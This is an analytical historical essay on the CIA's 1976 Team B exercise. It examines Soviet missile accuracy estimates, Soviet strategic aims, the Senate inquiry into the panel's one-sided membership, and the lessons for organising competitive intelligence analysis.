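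A change of 70 metres may look trivial, but a silo is a small, hard target. Suppose that warheads scatter around it in a circular bell curve, half of them within one CEP. If LR (lethal radius) is the distance within which a warhead destroys the silo, the chance that one reliable warhead succeeds is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius is assumed to be 400 metres, a CEP of 400 metres gives an LR/CEP ratio of 1 and a 50% chance of destroying the target. With a CEP of 470 metres, the ratio is about 0.85, its square is 0.72 and the chance is 39%. With the archival CEP of 700 metres, the square of the ratio is 0.33 and the chance is 20%. Revising the CEP from 470 to 400 metres therefore added 11 percentage points to an estimate that was already almost double the 20% implied by the archival figure.

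A lethal radius of 400 metres is generous for most Soviet warheads. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) put the radius for a half-megaton warhead against a Minuteman silo at roughly 300 metres. Using a CEP of 250 metres for the improved missiles that the Soviets had tested from 1977, they calculated a 63% chance of destroying the silo, which matches the formula. The table applies both radii to the American and Soviet figures.

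| CEP | Origin of the figure | Success if LR is 400 m | Success if LR is 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 m | American estimate, 1974 | 39% | 25% |
| 400 m | American estimates after 1976 | 50% | 32% |
| 700 m | Soviet records, first SS-18 | 20% | 12% |
| 250 m | American estimate, improved missiles | 83% | 63% |
| 370 m | Soviet records, improved SS-18 | 56% | 37% |

The mistake about the improved missiles was more damaging. After the Soviets began testing them in October 1977, American analysts estimated their CEP at 220–280 metres, while Soviet planners, using their own test results, put it at 350–400. By 1981 the estimators thought that an attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75–80 per cent of the Minuteman force, rising to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability", a period of several years in which Moscow could exploit this threat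 before new American missiles arrived. Podvig redid the calculation with the Soviet data and found that in 1991 the Soviet force could barely destroy the 75–80 per cent estimated for 1981. Missiles with a CEP of 220 metres did not enter service until 1988.

Historians disagree about how much the outside panels were to blame for the CIA's later overestimates. von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, writes that the panels' worst-case figures skewed those estimates. Garthoff says the panels' unproven assertions had no influence, and attributes the overestimates to the missile tests, which went better than American analysts had expected. The timing mostly supports Garthoff. The panel may well have caused the estimate to change from 470 to 400 metres, but Podvig considers that change minor, and the large change came after the tests. Garthoff also suspects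 that analysts were partly making up for having underestimated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s. If they believed they had, they were wrong about the missiles that entered service from 1974, which were less accurate than estimated.

The archival figures also have weaknesses. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, but American silos were 8,000–9,000 kilometres away, and errors normally grow with range. Soviet engineers recorded a maximum error, which Podvig divided by 2.3 to get the CEP. But the figures have good independent support. In 1985, American analysts without access to these papers revised their estimate of the improved SS-19's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390, which is within Podvig's range of 350–430 metres.

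Even if the exaggerated accuracy figures had been right, a Soviet attack on American missile silos would have been extremely risky. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that two perfectly reliable warheads would destroy a silo 86% of the time, but that a more plausible reliability of 75% cut this to 72%. Some errors, such as those caused by unexpected winds over a missile field, would push many warheads off target in the same direction, and the first explosions could destroy warheads arriving after them. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the American land-based missiles, which were only a quarter of American strategic forces. The Senate Intelligence Committee had credited the outside critics with some valid technical points, but their claims about Soviet missile accuracy turned out to be wrong.

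### What the Soviet leaders wanted

Podvig argues that the Soviet record strongly contradicts the idea that Soviet leaders were trying to acquire the means for a first strike, which they lacked. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet officials fought over nuclear strategy in what became known as the "small civil war". They could keep their existing missiles, which were so vulnerable that they were useful mainly for striking first, or build a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. They chose the second option and invested in hardened silos, mobile launchers, early-warning radars and missiles that could be fired within three minutes of an attack on their silo. They also tested a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy, but shelved it in 1980. Podvig finds nothing in the documents to suggest that a first strike was an objective.

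The guided warhead is his best evidence, since a government intent on destroying silos would have wanted it badly. Hardened silos are more ambiguous evidence because they are useful in any kind of nuclear war. Kataev dealt with weapons programmes rather than war plans, so the lack of any mention of a first strike in his papers is weaker evidence than their data on missiles.

Interviews with former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials mostly contradict Team B, according to Burr and Savranskaya. BDM, a Pentagon contractor, collected the interviews for a 1995 study sponsored by Andrew Marshall, who had briefed Team B in 1976. By the late 1960s the Soviet leadership had accepted that nuclear forces served to deter. A Defence Ministry study in 1968 showed that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Official ideology still held that the country could survive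 such a war, but according to the interviews nobody in the leadership believed it.

This casts some doubt on Team B's trust in what Soviet leaders told their own officials. The panel may have understood the doctrine correctly but misjudged the people who professed it.

Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. They had studied satellite photographs of American silos, found them lightly protected and close together, and decided that such vulnerable missiles must be meant for firing first. Team B had drawn an equally alarming conclusion from heavily protected Soviet command posts, so it seems that sufficiently worried analysts can interpret either strong or weak protection as a sign of aggression.

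The interviews support Team B on two points. The Soviets did seek superiority, especially in the number of land-based missiles, because they feared that the Americans would otherwise pull ahead. American analysts had also underrated the possibility of Soviet pre-emption, meaning an attack launched because the enemy seems about to attack. Pre-emption was never official doctrine, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, strongly opposed it, but it remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, likewise found that Soviet targeting doctrine had called for pre-emption until at least 1968–69, and apparently until 1975. Team B had correctly written that the Soviets believed they must be ready to strike first if war appeared imminent. This mattered because American preparations in a crisis might have provoked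 the attack they were meant to deter.

The interviews recorded old men's memories of decisions made decades earlier, and former officials have an obvious reason to describe their aims as defensive. Kataev was among those interviewed, so the interviews and Podvig's archive are not fully independent. Marshall himself was not persuaded by the study's claim that the defence industry, more than the high command, had driven the buildup.

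Team B also expected that Moscow might become much bolder within ten years. The Soviets did invade Afghanistan in 1979, but Garthoff notes that by the end of that period Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and urging radical disarmament.

### Were the official estimates too low?

Team B's defenders can fairly say that it was right about the 1960s. In 1964 the estimators expected the Soviets to have 400–700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but there were 1,371. Even Garthoff finds it hard to understand why they were so slow to see that Moscow wanted parity. Yet the Air Force, which took a much darker view of Soviet aims, also guessed too low, predicting only 600–900.

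Garthoff's own history also supports Team B's complaint about the estimates of weapons aimed at Europe and China. In 1960 the estimators expected the Soviets to stop at about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviets built 709. He attributes the underestimate to mirror-imaging, since American analysts regarded Europe and Asia as peripheral and assumed that the Soviets did too. Team B arguably made a similar mistake when it judged the Backfire and the SS-20 by whether they could reach the United States.

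The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the report on broader grounds. It credits Team B with exposing mirror-imaging and the neglect of Soviet culture and politics, and argues that these faults still distort American assessments of adversaries. That defence has some force, since the Intelligence Community Staff had upheld part of this criticism in 1977. But valid criticism of analysts' methods does not show that their current numbers are too low.

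By 1976 the CIA's forecasts of Soviet strategic forces were mostly too high. The CIA reviewed them in 1989 in *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, which Garthoff summarises. Every yearly estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. The estimators expected 10 of 17 new or improved systems too early, and only one too late. In 1975 they predicted that the Soviets would replace 94 per cent of their old heavy bombers by 1985, but the true figure was about 15 per cent. The overstated estimates included those of 1974 and 1975, which Team B and its sponsors attacked as complacent.

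Forecasts of Soviet warhead numbers got worse after Team B. From 1970 to 1977 they tended to be high, but the actual number fell within the predicted range. From 1978 to 1985 the actual number was below the entire range every year. This was partly because the United States never ratified SALT II, so estimators allowed for the possibility that the Soviet Union would ignore its limits. In 1981–82 they predicted that the Soviets would have about 10,000 warheads on land-based missiles by 1988. According to Podvig, the Soviets had planned since the early 1970s to reach 6,200–6,500 by the early 1980s and stay there.

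## Did the choice of members decide the result?

Team B acknowledged in the introduction to its report that the organisers had "deliberately selected" its members from experienced analysts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The mandate also favoured this view, because the panel had to consider only whether a good case existed that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates held. It had no instructions for what to do if the evidence suggested a smaller threat.

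The ground rules had not called for a one-sided team. Cherne required only that the outside experts know the subject, qualify for security clearances and have no part in writing the estimate. Bush described a narrower purpose in his covering memorandum to the 1976 estimate, preserved with Stoertz's *SSCI Statement on A/B Team Exercise* (1978). He wanted to find out whether people known for "more somber views" could present the evidence convincingly enough to change the estimators' judgements. By that description, the team was one-sided by design. But such an experiment can show only whether hawks are able to persuade the estimators, not whether the hawks are right.

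The mandate was also easy to satisfy. A good case can exist for a view that is probably false, so even a balanced panel might have found one. Team B went much further. Pipes writes that it found the evidence "beyond reasonable doubt" that Soviet leaders rejected mutual assured destruction and regarded nuclear weapons as tools for winning a war. The choice of members probably mattered most here, because nobody on the panel had much reason to ask whether the evidence proved this view or only made a good case for it. Pipes recalls heated arguments over the last part of the report, and for a while the panel expected to need majority and minority statements, but the organisers had picked the members for their broadly similar views.

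### The Senate inquiry

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome of the panel on Soviet objectives. It held Bush and PFIAB responsible because they had set up the exercise so that Team B represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". It also found that officials had supervised Team B fairly loosely. The committee considered outside review legitimate and thought the two technical panels had been constructive. It declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

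Pipes agrees with the committee that the agencies sent analysts who were too junior for the debate. He writes that some were barely out of graduate school and would have felt intimidated "even if they had had a better case to make". If so, Team B's win in the November confrontation does not show which side had the better case.

The committee rejected the idea that Team B had faced a team of doves, because the agencies held a broad range of views. One senior official on the director's staff, who had written most of the Air Force dissents that Team B praised, wrote in a CIA memorandum of 18 February 1977 that he would have signed the Team B report. Senator Malcolm Wallop, in separate views attached to the committee's report, replied that officials who shared Team B's view had long been confined to "little footnotes" while the main text of the estimates stayed dovish. Both points seem fair.

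Pipes thought the inquiry was itself rigged. Harold Ford, the staff member who drafted the report, had recently retired from the CIA and later returned to it. According to Pipes, Ford interviewed some members of Team B only briefly and relied mainly on Paisley, the panel's CIA liaison. The CIA's *Meeting with Hal Ford* (1976) records that two days after the *New York Times* story, Ford already understood that the panel was predisposed to criticise "by inclination as well as charter". But Team B had written much the same about itself, so this is poor evidence that Ford was prejudiced.

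The committee also let Pipes, Nitze and Graham reply to its classified draft, which they read in 1977. They objected to accusations that Team B had ignored raw data, colluded with PFIAB and reached its conclusions before seeing the evidence. The committee rechecked the record, and the published version left out the personal attacks, as Pipes concedes, but kept the judgement about the panel's composition.

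Senator Gary Hart went further than his colleagues, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He concluded from the board's correspondence that its members called the estimates deficient simply because they disagreed with the conclusions. Cahn (1993), in *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*, adds that President Ford faced a challenge from the right of his party in 1976 and allowed the experiment to placate that wing. The timing fits, but a secret exercise was an unlikely way to please voters, and the board had been pressing for such an exercise since August 1975.

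Pipes called Hart's charge slander against two dozen distinguished people. But the result could be biased even if everyone acted in good faith, because a board that believed the estimates were too mild could appoint experts who agreed and get the answer it expected.

Senator Daniel Moynihan defended the selection, arguing that it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with past estimates if the aim was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. A similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of analysts who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good argument for a post-mortem, when the direction of the error is known, but a much weaker one for a new estimate, which may err the other way. Official forecasts of Soviet forces had been too low in the 1960s but were mostly too high by the mid-1970s, so the board chose dissenters suited to correcting the earlier mistake.

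Moynihan, defending Team B, also proposed judging each line of argument by how well it had "predicted and explained recent events". He thought the estimates had failed this test and that Team B might do better. Given what later emerged about Soviet forces and plans, Team B did badly on it too. Pipes did not accept this. Stoertz, answering his 1986 article, suggested that Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on the claim that Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war. Pipes replied that Soviet writers had toned down their boasts largely because of the publicity about Team B, an explanation that could be used to dismiss almost any moderate Soviet statement as evidence against him.

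Wallop objected to the inquiry's whole approach because he thought it logically impossible to judge the quality of opposing arguments without asking which was true. The accuracy panel supports his view. The committee praised the panel's give-and-take with the estimators, but the panel's advice moved the official figure further from the truth.

Still, the committee could not supply what Wallop was asking for in 1978, when the Soviet archives were closed. Critics could object to a one-sided panel without knowing whether its conclusions were correct. Such a panel may also turn out to be right by luck, and that would not be a good reason to appoint another one like it.

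### What can a one-sided brief show?

Pipes's main defence was that he had done what CIA officials told him to do. He had asked whether the panel should judge between competing views or advocate an alternative, and they told him to argue strongly, which implied advocacy. He added that a factual claim is true or false whatever the speaker's motives. He wrote that nobody would accuse a doctor of ill will for diagnosing a terminal illness, and that the patient would at most seek another opinion.

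The comparison doesn't help him much. Patients trust a diagnosis because they assume the doctor would have said so if they were healthy. If a relative had searched for doctors known to find that illness, the diagnosis would be much weaker evidence, even if the doctor was honest.

Some purely illustrative numbers make the point. Suppose a reader gives a 40% probability to the claim that Soviet aims are more ambitious than the estimates hold. A panel of known hawks would endorse the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. After the panel endorses it, the probability is:

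(0.40 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.38 ÷ 0.92, or about 41%.

The reader has learned almost nothing. If a mixed panel would endorse the claim 80% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, its endorsement would raise the probability from 40% to 64% (0.32 ÷ 0.50).

This calculation applies only to the panel's verdict considered apart from its arguments. Pipes is right that readers can check an argument regardless of who made it. A one-sided brief can expose an unstated assumption, a contradiction between two estimates or neglected evidence, and Team B did some of this well. But an advocate has no duty to report the evidence on the other side, so readers cannot judge from the brief alone how likely its conclusion is.

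Secrecy made the choice of members matter more. Very few people could read Team B's report, which was still highly classified when Pipes complained about it in 1986. Newspaper readers learned the conclusion without the arguments, so they had little to judge it by except the reputations of the people who had reached it.

A more varied panel might also have caught mistakes. Team B described the Russian ideal of war as a "science of conquest", citing the title of a treatise by the eighteenth-century field marshal Alexander Suvorov. Cahn points out that the title means the science of winning, or of victory, which strategists everywhere study. Pipes knew Russian history far better than most of his critics, but a colleague who doubted Team B's thesis would have had a reason to question the translation.

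Paul Warnke, who became Carter's chief arms control negotiator, thought the problem went beyond the choice of members. *Remembering Team B* (Barry, 2004), a fiercely hostile article, quotes his argument that outsiders might usefully evaluate Soviet capabilities but that no "independent" analysis of Soviet objectives could achieve much. That seems too pessimistic, because the agencies had to judge Soviet objectives anyway, and outsiders could at least show where those judgements rested on assumption. But Warnke was right that data constrain a panel less when it studies intentions, so its members' prior beliefs influence its conclusions more.

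### Did Team B change the estimate?

Pipes writes that the October draft of the official estimate, prepared before the confrontation, differed little from earlier editions, but that the December version matched Team B's position. He suspected that Bush had ordered the revision and predicted that the drafts would prove him right once declassified, but he offered no direct evidence. Hostile writers gave a similar account. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Bush simply adopted Team B's findings as the official estimate. Both camps had reason to exaggerate the panel's influence, since Pipes wanted to show that it had succeeded and his critics wanted to show that it had corrupted the estimate.

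Officials had an incentive to play down Team B's influence. Bush wrote in his covering memorandum that the outside experts had "some effect", but that the estimate's starker tone continued a trend that had grown with the evidence of Soviet programmes. Stoertz likewise said that some adjustments responded to valid points from the three panels. A CIA staff paper, *NSC Meeting on Intelligence* (1977), said that Team B's report had "little effect", but the paper was a suggestion of what Bush should tell the National Security Council, not a study of the question. The Senate committee, which interviewed people on both sides, rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees".

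Other evidence also points to a modest effect. Team B itself wrote that the estimates had become more realistic over the previous two years, before the panel existed. The National Security Council's *Semiannual Review of the Intelligence Community* (1977) records Bush saying at a meeting on 13 January 1977 that the new estimate contained dissents by the Air Force and others whose views paralleled Team B's. The dissenters would have had little to object to if the main text had adopted those views.

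In the same month, Bush issued a second estimate, NIE 11-4-77, which dealt with Soviet objectives more broadly. The agencies agreed that the Soviets had never accepted mutual assured destruction and that their doctrine called for the ability to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. This was close to Team B's account of the doctrine. But the agencies remained divided on the more important question of whether Soviet leaders realistically expected to acquire that ability. Team B probably pushed an existing trend somewhat further without winning the main argument.

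Team B's effect on later analysts is harder to trace. Pipes claimed in 1986 that they had stopped mirror-imaging. In its 2025 defence of the report, the National Institute for Public Policy also credited Team B with changing the CIA's methods, though it thought some of the old faults persisted. It listed political pressure and rivalry between agencies among those faults but gave no current examples, so its argument is hard to test. Its reprint of the report replaces the sentence about the deliberate selection of members with an ellipsis, but keeps the panel's assurance that it had tried to be objective and non-partisan.

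### Did it feed the 1980s buildup?

Anne Cahn, a former arms control official in the Carter administration, and the historian John Prados examined whether the choice of members decided the result in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment*, a 1993 feature in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In a newspaper article that year, Cahn argued that Team B had shaped the "window of vulnerability" and helped prepare the way for a trillion-dollar military buildup. She drew on a study by the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, which found that military officials in the 1980s had exaggerated the Soviet threat. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary for most of that decade, did not really deny it, saying that one should always use a worst-case analysis and "if it was overkill, so be it."

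Weinberger's answer shows that Team B's way of thinking was common in the Reagan administration, but not that the administration learned it from Team B.

The personal connections are stronger evidence. Nitze, Pipes and Van Cleave took leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for higher defence spending and against SALT II. Ronald Reagan belonged to it, and Pipes counts nearly thirty of its members among the officials Reagan appointed in his first weeks in office. Pipes joined the National Security Council staff, and Time observed that his views matched the administration's in most respects.

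But Cahn dates the committee's formation to March 1976, five months before Team B first met. Its members were already organising around the beliefs they brought to Team B, and many of them would have campaigned for a buildup even if the CIA had never invited them in. Pipes made a similar point when he wrote that Team B had offered few new revelations and had mainly voiced doubts that were spreading among experts. Events mattered too. Fear for American missile silos grew mostly out of Soviet missile tests after October 1977, and the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan persuaded many people who had never heard of Team B.

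Team B's most likely contribution was to make the gloomy view of Soviet intentions respectable. Within about a year, Moynihan noticed that the idea of a Soviet drive for superiority had gone "from heresy to respectability" in official Washington. Presumably it helped that advocates could now cite a panel with access to classified information. That may have made it easier to win support for the buildup, but nobody has shown that the buildup would have been much smaller otherwise.

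### Other ways to organise a challenge

Bush told the National Security Council that the original concept was valid but had failed in practice, and he advised against making the exercise permanent. He complained mostly about leaks. Kissinger's objection was more fundamental. He said he could find a board of Nobel Prize winners to produce any conceivable alternative analysis, and that someone would exploit the result unless the government commissioned both a hard-line and a soft-line version.

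The Senate committee proposed a broadly representative panel under stricter supervision, but the actual change was milder. By 1986, according to Stoertz, the estimators were consulting more outsiders with a wider range of views, but as advisers rather than competitors. Moynihan and Wallop had feared this sort of arrangement because committees tend to seek agreement and hedge where their members still disagree. Wallop wanted separate teams, each making the best possible case.

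A panel with mixed views can still reach a strong conclusion, though. In 1998 a congressional commission under Donald Rumsfeld reviewed the official estimates of missile threats. Its nine members included Wolfowitz, but also Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent critic of missile defence. They unanimously warned that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States with a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to build one. Agreement deserves more weight when it comes from people who usually disagree, but it does not guarantee accuracy. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, but outsiders seldom know when a government has decided to build one, which makes the forecast hard to check.

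*A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a CIA manual, still uses the name "Team A/Team B" for a procedure closer to Wallop's. It is meant for cases where two competing views both have serious support. Each team builds its best case, and a jury of peers questions both and recommends further research. The 1976 exercise had no such jury, only a planned review by senior officials afterwards. The manual treats a challenge to a single dominant view as a separate technique, devil's advocacy, which better describes what Team B did.

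Moynihan was probably right that the challengers should believe what they argue. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that faced a genuine dissenter with groups in which someone had been assigned the role. The groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions. These experiments tested how small groups generate ideas, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of intelligence forecasts. They do suggest that a government wanting challenges from both hawks and doves should look for people who sincerely hold those views rather than assign people those positions.

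NIE 11-4-77, produced without an outside team, came close to giving Kissinger what he wanted. Bush explained in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush) to Recipients* that the estimate would help readers understand the argument but would not try to resolve it. One view was that Soviet leaders thought they could attain decisive superiority and expected to move closer to it over the next ten years. The other was that they were more worried about their economy, their technology and China, and sought advantages wherever they could without expecting to be able to win a nuclear war.

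The second view has held up better, and policymakers could read it in January 1977, when the estimate gave it about as much space as the first. But the estimate did not give the odds on either view or identify which agencies held each one, so readers had to choose for themselves.
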